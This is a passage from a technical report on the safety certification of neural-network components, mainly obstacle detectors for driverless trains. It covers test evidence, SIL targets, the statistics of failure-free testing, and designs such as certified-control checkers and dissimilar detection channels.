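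Even in a well-chosen cell, a test on one input is weaker evidence about the others than it would be in the groups of inputs that testers use for ordinary programs. If a program handles all speeds from 40 to 80 km/h with the same rule, a correct result at 60 is good evidence that it also handles 55 correctly. With a network, a correct result on one image provides no such assurance about a similar image, even if an engineer has put both in the same cell.

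### Why full code coverage says so little

Coverage has two parts. Requirements coverage measures whether every requirement has adequate tests, and Thomas and Conrad think the cells could handle it. Structural coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run, which helps to find functions that nobody specified.

For a network, structural coverage is easy to achieve and nearly worthless. Much of a typical network consists of calculations like this one, with far more inputs:

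y = max(0, 2a − b)

Every image passes through the same few lines of code. If training had produced a value of 20 instead of 2, the answers would be very different, but a single image would still run every line. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input reached 100% code coverage.

Researchers have instead tried measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Each neuron is a small calculation inside the network. Gannamaneni, Akila and colleagues found an upper limit on the coverage that images from inside the ODD can reach. A supplier therefore can't just demand 100%, and it can't dismiss the remaining neurons as dead code, because an unusual image might activate them. Activating a neuron once also doesn't show that it responds correctly in combination with others. Thomas and Conrad conclude that no measure of structural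 coverage for learned components is universally accepted.

### Checking a network that reviewers cannot read

Nobody can review a network's parameters the way they would review a program, so verification has to rely mostly on tests. Dmitriev and colleagues accept that testing supports some verification objectives but say it does not solve the traceability and coverage problems.

Under TU Chemnitz's stricter reading of EN 50129, the supplier must first show by analysis that the network has learned the right thing, then confirm the analysis with tests. The researchers could not say how to do this analysis. They also ask how to prove that the training and test data are independent. If a camera films a worker for ten seconds and the developers use alternate frames for training and testing, the detector may do well only because it has already seen that worker.

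An automated search can find groups of people that the detector handles poorly, including groups no engineer had thought of separating. Weiß and colleagues used an AI model that matches pictures with text to describe each person in the test images by features such as age and clothing. A program then looked for combinations of these features where the detector did much worse than average. The search can find a group only if the features that define it are among those described. The descriptions also contain errors, so the search combines at most four features to keep those errors from spreading.

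Designers can mathematically guarantee that sufficiently small changes to an image won't make a network miss a person it has detected. They limit the network so that its score changes by at most K times the size of any change in the image. If the score exceeds the detection threshold by a margin m, no change smaller than m / K can bring it below the threshold. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues consider such guarantees relevant for safety-critical uses.

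The guarantee can be very narrow. Suppose the score is 0.9, the threshold is 0.5 and K = 2, so that m is 0.4 and m / K is 0.2. In a grey image with a million pixels and brightness from 0 to 1, changing every pixel by δ moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1,000 × δ. The guarantee therefore covers even changes of less than 0.0002, about a twentieth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. It protects against some deliberate tampering but does not cover the change in brightness when a cloud passes. It also applies only to images that someone has checked, because a wrong answer can be just as stable as a right one.

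### Hardware faults and wrong answers

The computer that runs a neural network can develop faults like any other. One flipped bit can change a stored parameter from 0.5 to a number with 39 digits. Suppliers can handle such faults with the methods in Annex B of EN 50129, such as checking the stored parameters regularly and comparing the results of two processors.

These methods don't help when the hardware is healthy and the network still misses a person, because both processors will miss the same person. In Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a group including Airbus, SNCF and Thales describes three errors that are part of learning itself:

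- the chosen type of network may be unable to represent the correct answer for every input;
- the training images are only a sample of what the train will meet;
- the training procedure may stop at parameters that are not the best available.

None of these is a breakdown, so a list of component failure modes will omit them. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes fault trees that show such deficiencies next to ordinary failures. An analyst can then see that "train does not brake for a person" may result from a broken camera or from a working detector that gives the wrong answer.

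TU Chemnitz classifies the wrong answers of a finished network as systematic faults, which fits the definitions in EN 50129. Training may involve chance, but once the developers freeze the parameters, the same input always gives the same output. The standard relies on strict development methods to keep systematic faults rare, whereas developers of a network know that some will remain. According to TU Chemnitz, the supplier then has to show how the system detects these faults and reaches a safe state, for instance with a separate monitor. The researchers expect this requirement to limit the use of AI at high SILs where no monitor can judge the network's answer.

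### Training software as a safety-related tool

TU Chemnitz compares training to coding, or to automatically translating a model into code. The training software therefore fits the description of a T3 tool in EN 50716, as do the programs that label, resize or generate training images.

Engineers can check a compiler by comparing its output with another compiler's, but they can't check training software this way because training has no single correct output. Two runs with different random starting values produce different parameters, and both networks may be acceptable. If a programming mistake shifts the labels by a few pixels whenever the software shrinks an image, training will still finish without an error message, and the detector may still find most people. Its weakness with small, distant figures would look like an ordinary limit of the technology.

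In 2022, TU Chemnitz knew of no professional AI software that met the criteria for pre-existing software in a safety case.

A supplier can still do a good deal:

- record the versions of the software, data and settings, as well as the random starting values, so that it can repeat the training;
- run the tool on a small task with a known answer;
- train a second network with different software and compare the results in each cell;
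- test the final version on the train's own computer, since converting a network for that computer can change its answers.

These checks would probably expose many gross faults, and the record would help to investigate the others. They cannot show that the training software produced the right network, so the argument still depends on independent tests of the network.

### What retraining does to old evidence

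Zeller and colleagues expect suppliers to update learned components throughout their service life, because the data cannot cover every unusual case. A supplier might retrain a detector after an anomaly in service, after its surroundings change, or because the law requires new tests.

An impact analysis can often confine a change in an ordinary program to one module, but retraining can alter every parameter. In the four-cell example, suppose the supplier adds 3,000 images of people lying on the track at dusk and trains version 2:

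| Cell | Missed by version 1 | Missed by version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, standing | 16 of 8,000 | 40 of 8,000 |
| Daylight, crouching or lying | 12 of 400 | 3 of 400 |
| Dusk, standing | 9 of 1,500 | 18 of 1,500 |
| Dusk, crouching or lying | 23 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| All cells | 60 of 10,000 | 62 of 10,000 |

Both weak cells now pass, but the cell for people standing at dusk, which used to pass, now fails because the detector misses 1.2% of them. The supplier has to repeat the tests in every cell. It should also check individual images, because a cell may have the same number of misses as before but on entirely different images.

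Repeated testing also makes the test data weaker evidence. If developers keep adjusting the network until it passes on the same 10,000 images, those images have in effect become training data. The supplier needs new images for the final test, preferably held by someone outside the development team.

Zeller and colleagues propose a controlled pipeline for this. Each new version goes through data checks, training, tests of the network alone, simulation, tests on the real hardware and field tests, first in shadow mode and then in control of the train. An independent assessment then precedes release, and monitoring in service supplies data for the next version.

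The pipeline makes it much harder to skip a step, and automation can make repeating the tests affordable. But Zeller and colleagues leave open how an assessor could reuse earlier results for a changed system, and how to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or the ODD change. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues add that managing changes to the ODD is slow and expensive. Until someone settles these questions, a cautious supplier will reuse the evidence on the unchanged hardware and treat most of the evidence on the network's behaviour as no longer valid.

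### The report section by section

Thomas and Conrad estimate that cells, tests and good data could bring a learned component to roughly basic integrity, or perhaps to an initial SIL. The substitutes in the table below are the best available for the component, but they therefore do not reach SIL 4. The table draws on TU Chemnitz's list of open points for each section of the technical safety report and on the repairs discussed above.

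| Section of the report | Usual evidence | What is missing for a learned component | Best substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Introduction | Design overview and established safety principles | Established safety principles for learned software | Measurable ODD limits and a clear statement of what the network is trusted to do |
| 2. Correct operation: requirements | Complete, testable specification | A complete definition of the task | Requirements for each cell and for the data |
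| 2. Correct operation: traceability | Links from requirements to code and tests | Links from requirements to parameters | Links from each cell to its data, tests and network version |
| 2. Correct operation: verification | Reviews, static analysis or proof, code coverage | A readable design and a useful measure of structural coverage | Independent tests in each cell, searches for weak groups, guarantees for small changes |
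| 2. Correct operation: tools | Validated compiler or checks on its output | A known correct result of training | Repeatable training and independent tests of the finished network |
| 3. Effects of faults | Failure rates, fault detection and a safe state | A way to notice wrong answers from healthy hardware | Annex B methods for the hardware and a separate monitor for the answers |
| 4. External influences | Tests in heat, vibration and electrical interference | Proof that the data cover all light, weather and dirt on the lens | The usual tests, plus cells for these conditions |
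| 5. Application conditions | Precise rules for users | Full knowledge of where the network fails | ODD limits that equipment can monitor |
| 6. Safety qualification tests | Supervised trial after validation | An agreed basis for the length and conditions of the trial | Shadow running of a frozen version next to the existing system |
| Any section, after retraining | Impact analysis and selected retests | A reason to keep old results on the network's behaviour | Tests in every cell, with fresh images for the final check |

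## What target a learned function must meet and how much testing would show it

The invented detector in the four-cell example could miss at most 1% of the people in each cell. The safe.trAIn project set the same limit for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. SIL 4 instead requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. With a thousand trains, a supplier could collect enough encounters to test the 1% limit in a few months, but testing the SIL 4 limit would take decades.

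### How two German projects set their targets

*Risk Analysis for Automatic Train Operation* (Braband, Kinas and colleagues, 2023) describes ATO-RISK, a study for the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research that derived safety requirements for driverless main-line trains. A fully quantitative analysis needs reliable estimates of many parameters, and Germany has too few data for that, so the project used a risk score matrix from the German standard DIN VDE V 0831-103. Analysts list the functions that automation takes over and work out what could happen if each one fails. They assign each failure to an accident class based on a severe but credible outcome rather than the average one. They then give credit for barriers that might still prevent the accident and read the safety requirement from the matrix.

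As a check, the project also estimated how reliably people do these tasks today. Braband and colleagues liken the two analyses to a two-channel computer with a comparator, but both start from the same system definition, so neither is likely to reveal a function that the definition omits. According to Thomas and Conrad, the requirements for selected functions range from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases.

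In safe.trAIn, Meller and colleagues started from the finding that a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year. They therefore chose to measure the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which here is the share of encounters in which the detector fails. Safety experts derived the 1% limit with event trees. An event tree starts with an event, such as an obstacle on the track, and branches wherever things can go well or badly. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of its outcome.

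As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in two years, one missed obstacle in five leads to a death, and the railway tolerates one such death per train in a thousand years. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) must then be no higher than 0.001 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 1%. If the train meets obstacles twice as often, the limit falls to 0.5%.

The targets differ partly because ATO-RISK covered many functions, including the detection of fire and smoke on board, while safe.trAIn covered only one. They also differ in form, since the event trees give a share of encounters rather than a rate per hour. The two projects agree on obstacle detection, for which Meller and colleagues equate 1% with SIL 2 and report that ATO-RISK confirmed this level. Siemens Mobility took part in both projects, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between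 unconnected projects would be.

Neither project concluded that obstacle detection needs SIL 4, largely because other equipment still prevents many of the worst accidents. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) also accounts for such barriers, for example train protection, before assigning SILs to automated driving functions. Engineers designed these barriers for trains with drivers, so the analysis had to assess how well they work without one. A learned component that replaced a SIL 4 barrier, such as train detection for an interlocking, would still have to meet SIL 4.

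### Where 1% falls on the SIL scale

IEC 61508 has a separate scale for low-demand functions, which have to act no more than once a year:

| Level | PFD |
|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to below 0.01% |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to below 0.1% |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to below 1% |
| SIL 1 | 1% to below 10% |

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) of exactly 1% is in SIL 1, and SIL 2 starts just below that. The safe.trAIn target therefore falls in SIL 2 only if the detector has to do better than 1%, and then only at the least demanding end of the range.

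The railway SIL table uses rates per hour. At one encounter a year, a detector with a PFD of 1% has 0.01 / 8,760, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, dangerous failures per hour, again just inside SIL 1. At one encounter in two years, the rate is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, in the SIL 2 band. At ten encounters a year, it is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and the detector doesn't reach SIL 1.

The frequency of obstacles therefore matters as much as the quality of the detector, and it varies between railways. *Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) covers two years of accidents in one European region. The three most frequent types were collisions with wild animals, people and trees. Assuming a fleet of about 140 trains, a train had an accident of each type about once every one or two years. This estimate leaves out obstacles that drivers avoided. To use the low-demand scale there, a supplier would have to show that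 most of these obstacles are not dangerous.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that the target accuracy for AI models is typically 80 to 99%, and that this falls short of the rates SILs require. The gap depends on how often the train needs the function. A detector that meets one obstacle a year and makes an error in 1% of cases may be close to SIL 2. With the same error rate, a network that read a signal every minute would make a mistake about every 100 minutes.

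### The human driver as a reference

A railway could instead require the detector to be at least as good as the driver it replaces. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) argues that EU law allows a driver to serve as the reference system if the functions and interfaces are similar. It reports a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. For other sensors, the supplier would need a different reference system or another way to show that the risk is acceptable.

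The driver's performance is hard to measure. Tagiew and Balaji present 711 reactions by 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, 90 or 180 cm wide, which appeared about 800 m ahead. The published data give reaction times and distances but not how many cubes the drivers missed, which a PFD requires. The drivers also met up to eight cubes in about half an hour, so they were probably more alert for obstacles than a driver who rarely sees one.

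Tagiew and Balaji also collected results from field experiments. In one German series, drivers typically saw a person at 240 m by day and at less than 60 m at night. Even if the driver braked as soon as the person came into view at 240 m, a train that needs 550 m to stop from 100 km/h would still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reached the person.

Lahneche and colleagues looked at how many collisions drivers avoid. Railways seldom record near misses, so the number of obstacles on the track is unknown. Lahneche and colleagues inferred it from accidents at night and in curves, where they assumed that no driver can stop in time. Trains did 41.55% of their running by day on straight track, but only 33.72% of the 611 usable accidents happened there. If drivers made no difference, the two percentages should be about equal. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is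 then

1 − (33.72 / 41.55) / (66.28 / 58.45) ≈ 28%.

The uncertainty range is 16 to 40%, and the paper's conclusion rounds the result to 30%. Across all conditions, drivers avoid about 12%.

These figures depend on the assumption that obstacles are equally common by day and night, and on straight and curved track. Drivers avoid more than 28% if people walk on the track mostly by day, and fewer if animals cross mostly at night. The study also used a threshold of 10 km for the radius of a curve. Over 550 m, a curve that gentle stays within 4 m of the driver's line of sight, so drivers can often see round it. The accident database also includes thrown stones, where braking doesn't help. Both points suggest that the true share is higher. Four of the six researchers worked at Futurail, a company that develops self-driving trains and could benefit from a low estimate of human performance.

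Even if the 30% figure is right, it doesn't justify letting a detector miss 70% of people, because a driver may see every obstacle and still be unable to stop for most of them. Late braking also helps by making the collision less severe.

Thomas and Conrad note that another common assumption, one human error in a thousand hours, leads to comparatively strict targets for a detector. They regard using the driver as a reference as an open question, and mention a German specification on human performance, DIN SPEC 91516, that was still in preparation in 2025. The existing measurements are a better guide to the range a detector needs than to how often it may fail.

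### Recall per image and recall per encounter

Developers usually report a detector's *recall*, the number of people it finds divided by the number it should have found. In safe.trAIn, Meller and colleagues use the formula

PFD = 1 − recall.

A recall of 99% therefore gives a PFD of 1%, but only if recall is measured per encounter. Developers often measure it per image, and a camera takes many images during one encounter.

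Suppose a train approaches a person 100 times at 100 km/h. The camera takes an image every 25 m from a distance of 1,000 m, which makes 40 images per encounter. The train needs 550 m to stop. Three invented detectors give these results:

| Behaviour of the detector | Recall per image | Encounters in which the train cannot stop in time |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 4 scattered images in every encounter | 90% | 0 of 100 |
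| Misses all 40 images in 10 encounters | 90% | 10 of 100 |
| Finds everyone, but only from 500 m | 50% | 100 of 100 |

The first two detectors have the same recall per image, but the first is perfect for this purpose and the second fails ten times as often as the safe.trAIn target allows. Real misses tend to cluster as in the second row, because a dark coat or low sun affects the whole approach. Assuming that the images are independent, and so calculating the chance of missing all 40 as 0.1⁴⁰, would therefore be a serious mistake.

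Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) reports a similar difference between results for single images and for whole encounters in tests of automatic stabling, in which a train drives itself to where it will be parked. The detector's remaining misses were mainly in distant or crowded scenes, and it found the obstacles that mattered most in the test scenarios. The camera measured distances to within about 10% up to 100 m. A train braking at 0.7 m/s² can stop within 100 m only if it is going no faster than about 43 km/h. That range may be enough for parking a train, but missing distant obstacles would matter far more on a main line.

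Results from different developers are hard to compare. Tagiew (2023), in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, proposed a common measure for obstacle detection and asked developers to submit their results. Public image collections are of limited help because, according to *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025), they have too few sequential images and too little operating context. In a quick check for that paper, a detector trained on one such collection failed to find a railway signal at 400 m.

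Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. A detector that reported a person in every image would have a recall of 100% but would prevent the train from moving. Rosic, Stamenkovic and colleagues note that obstacle detection must meet its safety requirements without making rail traffic worse. In the stabling tests, false alarms came from people standing behind the safety line on platforms and from trains on neighbouring tracks in curves. A supplier could reduce these by making the detector less sensitive, but it would then probably miss more people. Recall and false alarms must therefore be measured on the same version of the detector with the same settings.

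### How many encounters without a miss

If a detector misses a share p of encounters, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it misses none in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the supplier needs enough encounters that a detector with a PFD of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of such a perfect result:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

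The supplier therefore needs 299 encounters without a miss. If the detector misses one, the condition becomes

0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

and the supplier needs 473 encounters. It must choose the permitted number of misses before the test. A supplier who simply continues after each miss until the numbers look good gives a poor detector several chances to pass.

A detector must be much better than the target to be likely to pass. One with a PFD of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss. At a PFD of 0.1%, the chance is 74%.

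In the four-cell example, the detector missed 9 of 1,500 people standing at dusk, or 0.6%, and passed. But a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would miss 9 or fewer about 7% of the time, so the result does not show at 95% confidence that the PFD is below 1%. The confidence calculation applies to each cell separately, so with a thousand cells the supplier would need at least 299,000 encounters.

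The encounters must also be independent. Suppose a supplier stages 300 encounters at 30 places, ten at each. Encounters at the same place share the background, the light and perhaps the person. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number in each group and ρ measures how similar samples in the same group are. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 encounters count as only about 55 independent ones. A test with no failures would then show a PFD below about 5%, not 1%.

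### From encounters to operating hours

For a rate of λ dangerous failures per hour, the chance of no dangerous failure in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% at T = 3.0 / λ. The next table assumes 1,000 trains running day and night, each meeting one dangerous obstacle a year.

| Claim at 95% confidence | Evidence without a failure | Time with 1,000 trains |
|---|---|---|
| PFD below 1% | 299 encounters | About 4 months |
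| PFD below 0.01%, the SIL 4 limit for low demand | About 30,000 encounters | About 30 years |
| Rate below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the SIL 2 limit | 3 × 10⁶ hours | About 4 months |
| Rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the SIL 4 limit | 3 × 10⁸ hours | About 34 years |
| Rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 × 10⁹ hours | About 340 years |

Trains that run 5,000 hours a year would need about 60 years for 10⁻⁸ and 600 years for 10⁻⁹. If the software changed in that time, it would be unclear which earlier hours still counted. A single failure would increase the required hours by more than half.

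Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software in a practical amount of time. They added that running several different programs together does not solve the problem, because nobody can test whether the programs fail independently at such low rates. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion that year. They pointed out that if the only evidence is a long run without failure, the chance of an equally long failure-free run afterwards is about even.

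This result means that statistical testing alone cannot demonstrate SIL 4 for either learned or conventional software. Testing could still demonstrate the 1% target, which takes hundreds of encounters. Makers of conventional SIL 4 software rely on strict methods and readable designs instead of statistics alone, but these are not available to the same extent for a trained network.

Some researchers are more optimistic about combining statistics with other evidence. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), on driverless freight trains, statistically assesses misclassifications by neural networks and conventional image processing. It obtains an acceptable hazard rate "under certain not unreasonable assumptions". An assessor would have to decide whether those assumptions hold on the line in question, particularly whether the test images represent what the trains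 will meet.

### Can earlier evidence shorten the test?

Bayesian statistics offer a formal way to use earlier evidence. Before the test, the supplier assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities with the results.

Suppose earlier evidence makes it 90% likely that a detector has a PFD of 0.1% and 10% likely that it has a PFD of 5%. After 100 encounters without a miss, the probability of the worse case falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. But the result depends heavily on which PFDs the supplier considered possible. If the worse case is a PFD of 1% instead of 5%, its probability falls only to about 4%.

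At SIL 4, the test adds very little confidence. Suppose the supplier sees a 90% chance that the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour and a 10% chance that it is 10⁻⁷. A million hours of testing without a failure would lower that 10% only to 9.1%. Nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the test, as Littlewood and Strigini also warned.

For a conventional program, decades of experience with similar programs and methods can provide some of that evidence. There is much less experience with learned components, and results from an older version may no longer apply after retraining. The calculation also does not correct for poor samples, so if the 100 encounters all involve the same five dummies, the supplier learns far less than the calculated result would indicate.

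### Can simulation supply the missing encounters?

A simulator can produce 299 encounters in minutes and 30,000 in days, including ones too dangerous to stage with real people. This makes it very useful for finding weaknesses. Engineers can then try the specific cases the function missed in simulation on a test track.

A lack of misses in simulation is weaker evidence, because simulated rain may lack the smear that a wiper leaves on the glass, and simulated people may all walk in the same few ways. A thousand versions of one scene with slightly different light are also closely related samples, so the supplier soon learns little from adding more.

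Engineers can stage some encounters with a person both on a track and in the simulator, then compare the results image by image. If the detector finds the person at similar distances in both, that is evidence that the simulator is realistic for similar scenes. Agreement on adults standing in daylight is only weak evidence that it is realistic for a child lying in snow.

Real tests can also miss failures that affect only a rare group. Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2024) warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* that purely statistical measures can overlook rare situations in which a function consistently performs poorly. Suppose a detector misses every wheelchair user but nobody else, and wheelchair users make up 0.3% of encounters. The detector has a 41% chance of passing a test of 299 random encounters. Its overall PFD of 0.3% would meet the target, although its PFD for wheelchair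 users is 100%. The supplier therefore needs separate targets for such groups and must stage or simulate encounters to get enough examples.

### Running in the background of a driven train

A detector can also monitor the track while a driver remains in control. Railvolution's *Innovative obstacle detection system is being tested for the first time* (2024) describes such a trial by Siemens Mobility and S-Bahn Berlin. The equipment records data during normal passenger service in a range of weather and route conditions, and engineers use the data to refine the system and its sensor positions.

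This method samples real operation more directly than any other. It is particularly good for measuring false alarms, because ten trains each running 5,000 hours a year provide 50,000 hours of running on ordinary track, most of it without obstacles.

Dangerous encounters accumulate much more slowly. If each train meets one a year, ten trains would need about 30 years to record 299. People on platforms and beside the track are far more common, but they stand in different places and often in better light, so they cannot substitute for people in the train's path. Ten trains on the same line also pass the same bridges, trees and stations every day, so the hours they record are not fully independent samples.

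Someone also has to find out what the detector missed. The driver cannot provide a complete list, especially at night, and neither can a second detector trained on similar images. People are in the train's path so rarely that a small random sample of recordings for review might not include any. It would be better to combine driver reports and accident records with recordings from different sensors, and have people review every disagreement. Cases that all these sources miss would still not be counted, so the measured PFD would be too low.

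## System designs that limit what a learned component must be trusted with

Testing can show that a learned component has a miss rate of 1%, but not that it meets a SIL 4 failure rate, so designers of driverless trains usually leave SIL 4 functions to conventional interlockings and train protection. The learned component takes over the driver's task of watching the track ahead, which has a less demanding safety target.

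This division works only if the conventional equipment is independent of the new parts. Europe's Rail assumes in its safety analysis that barriers such as train protection are fully independent of the automated driving functions. Even so, it could not confirm the designers' assumption that Basic Integrity is enough for the module that drives the train.

### Uses that would cross the line

A learned component must be trusted at SIL 4 if a SIL 4 function relies on its output. For example, train protection relies on knowing the train's position. If a learned component places the train 200 m behind its true position, train protection will start braking 200 m too late.

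*Optical Navigation in Unstructured Dynamic Railroad Environments* (2020), a paper on positioning with cameras, considers machine learning unsuitable at SIL 4 because the algorithms must be deterministic. A network with frozen parameters meets that requirement. The paper's other requirement, stating how accurate each individual measurement is, is harder to meet. TU Chemnitz used positioning by fibre-optic sensing as one of its two test cases and found that certification bodies had no standards for checking such a system.

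A learned component that reads lineside signals must also be trusted with safety wherever train protection does not enforce those signals. If it reads a red signal as green, the train can enter an occupied section even though the interlocking worked correctly. The train manufacturer CAF has demonstrated a driverless train in the Netherlands that responds to lineside signals, with trials that included heavy rain and night-time snow. Such a demonstration shows that the function can work, but not how often it fails.

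*Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues, 2022) examines one railway and one automotive example. In both, the learned models performed far below the safety objectives. The paper also questions several common remedies, including diverse models and monitors.

### A conventional checker with a veto

One remedy is to let a network propose an answer and have conventional software accept or reject it. Researchers at MIT call this certified control. The software company CLEARSY tried it for the International Union of Railways (UIC), as Henon (2025), in *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations*, describes:

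1. A neural network marks the path of the track in an image from one camera.
2. A safety controller looks for the two rails along that path in an image from another camera.
3. The controller checks that the rails are parallel and 1,435 mm apart, with realistic curves and slopes.
4. It calculates how far the track is free, or returns zero if a check fails.

CLEARSY trained the network on only 650 images from a train simulation game, and it was about 90% accurate. A wrong proposal should only make the train stop unnecessarily, because the safety argument relies on the controller alone.

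The technical safety report would have to show that an accepted path is free, that the controller's formulas are right, and that its code and hardware carry them out correctly. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs in Vital Railway Systems* (Lecomte, 2025) describes a controller for the same task developed with the B method, which Matra used for Line 14 in Paris. A proof in B can support the claim that the code carries out the formulas correctly.

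The weak point is the claim that an accepted path is free. Henon argues that only a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. But a train 3 m wide overhangs each rail by nearly 80 cm, so it would hit a person standing 30 cm outside a rail, even though that person hides neither rail from a camera in the middle of the cab. A person lying lengthwise between the rails doesn't hide them either. Even a perfectly programmed controller could accept the path in both cases.

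The study was a proof of concept, and Henon notes that a real system would combine several types of sensor. Its controller would also have to check the whole space the train passes through, which is much harder than checking two rails.

### KI-LOK's checks on shunting signals

The German project KI-LOK, which ran from 2021 to 2024, tested a checker on three shunting signs. One means stop and the other two allow movement. All three show a pair of semicircles, at angles of 0, 45 or 90 degrees.

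*Certified control for train sign classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2025) describes a checker for the output of a neural network. The network finds a sign, names it and draws a box around it. The checker cuts out the box, traces the outlines inside it and looks for two shapes of similar size at the expected angle. If it doesn't find them, it rejects the sign.

With the smallest of three networks, the checker reduced false detections from 17,440 to 1. It also rejected some correct detections, but the published figures are inconsistent about how many. The number of correct detections fell by 19%, whereas recall fell only from 71% to 66%. The test images were artificial, made by distorting a few pictures of signs and pasting them onto views from train cabs.

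The checker can't find a sign that the network has missed. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, therefore combined it with a map of signal positions. If the network finds no signal where the map shows one, the train stops. They simulated 500 runs through a shunting yard with each design:

| Safeguards | Safe runs | Distance travelled (units) |
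|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221 |
| Map | 82.8% | 248 |
| Map and checker | 63.0% | 217 |
| Map, and checker for all signs except stop | 80.4% | 247 |

Without safeguards, every run was safe only because the train soon stopped for a signal that didn't exist. Using the checker with the map made the train less safe than using the map alone. In some runs, the network correctly recognised permission to proceed, and the signal then changed to stop. The network recognised the change, but the checker rejected the detection, so the train kept its old permission and passed the signal. The map could not prevent this because the system had already found a signal at that position.

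Exempting stop signs from the check removed most of the harm. The remaining difference from the map alone, 80.4% against 82.8%, could easily be due to chance. A technical safety report would therefore have to show what happens after each rejection as well as how many errors the checker catches. The checker should be able to reject only outputs that let the train move.

Even the best of the designs that let the train make progress was unsafe in about one run in six. This is partly because the researchers did not try to build an excellent network. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach explain in the project's final report, *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* (2024), that they also wanted wrong answers to test their methods on. They see little prospect of extending the checker to other signs and objects.

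### Plausibility checks with maps and odometry

A map can reveal a signal that the network missed. To rely on one, the supplier has to show that the map is correct and up to date, and that the train's position is known accurately enough to identify the next signal. That position must not come from the network the map is used to check. If engineers move a signal, the check fails there until someone updates the map. A map also cannot show whether a signal is red or where a person is standing.

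Odometry, the measurement of how far the train has travelled, can help check detections when the train or the obstacle is moving. At 72 km/h, a person detected 300 m ahead should be 280 m ahead one second later. If the detection disappears, the system can keep braking until other evidence shows that the track is clear. The technical safety report would have to justify how long the system retains the detection, because people do step off the track. The check does not help if the network never detects the person.

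### Could the checker do the whole job?

Henon says the UIC controller is simple because it only examines the lines that the network proposes and doesn't have to find the track. This answers the objection that a supplier may not need the network if a conventional checker is good enough for SIL 4. The method works best for problems where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

This is convincing for rails and signs, where the network's detections give the checker something to examine. It doesn't work when the network misses a person, because the checker then has nothing to examine. A checker that could find everyone the network missed would be a complete obstacle detector, so the supplier could leave out the network. The UIC design partly avoids this problem by requiring evidence that the track is free instead of accepting a report that nobody is there.

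A supplier might also use a network to prevent unnecessary stops. A simple laser scanner could stop the train for any object, including a plastic bag, and the network could cancel the stop if it recognised a bag. But if it misclassified a crouching person as a bag, the train would hit them, so the network would again have to meet the target for the whole function.

### Two channels that each miss 5%

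Where no simple checker exists, designers can use several dissimilar detectors. For obstacle detection, the train should brake if any of them reports an obstacle, so the system misses an obstacle only if every detector misses it. The safe.trAIn design also includes dissimilar channels, but the project did not test them.

Suppose two channels each miss 5% of obstacles. If they fail independently, 0.25% of obstacles (0.05 × 0.05) are missed by both, but if they always miss the same obstacles, the figure is 5% and the second channel adds nothing.

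To find out where a pair falls between these limits, the supplier can run both channels on the same encounters and count the joint misses. Here are invented results for 1,000 encounters:

| | B detects | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| **A detects** | 920 | 30 |
| **A misses** | 30 | 20 |

Both channels missed the same 20 obstacles, or 2% of the total. If their misses had been independent, they would have had only two or three in common. B missed 40% of the obstacles that A missed, compared with the 5% expected if the misses were independent.

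The correlation r expresses this dependence as a single number. If each channel misses a share p, then

joint misses = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

In the example, r is about 0.37. To stay within safe.trAIn's 1% limit, the pair would need an r below about 0.16.

A supplier can't treat a passed statistical test as proof of independence, because the test may fail to detect dependence. With 1,000 encounters, a test at the usual 5% significance level would reject independence only if there were six or more joint misses. If the true rate of joint misses were 0.5%, twice the rate expected under independence, the test would fail to detect the dependence about 60% of the time.

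For a 1% target, the supplier can test the pair as one detector, which takes 299 encounters without a joint miss, and doesn't need to prove independence. Independence becomes essential only when the target is too low to test directly, but nobody can test for independence at such rates either, as Butler and Finelli argued.

When two detectors both miss an object, the most likely reason is a condition they share. A camera and a laser scanner may both fail in fog, and two networks trained on the same labels can learn the same omissions. The technical safety report would have to give separate results for such conditions and show that the voter meets the SIL of the function.

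### Six channels for a driverless freight train

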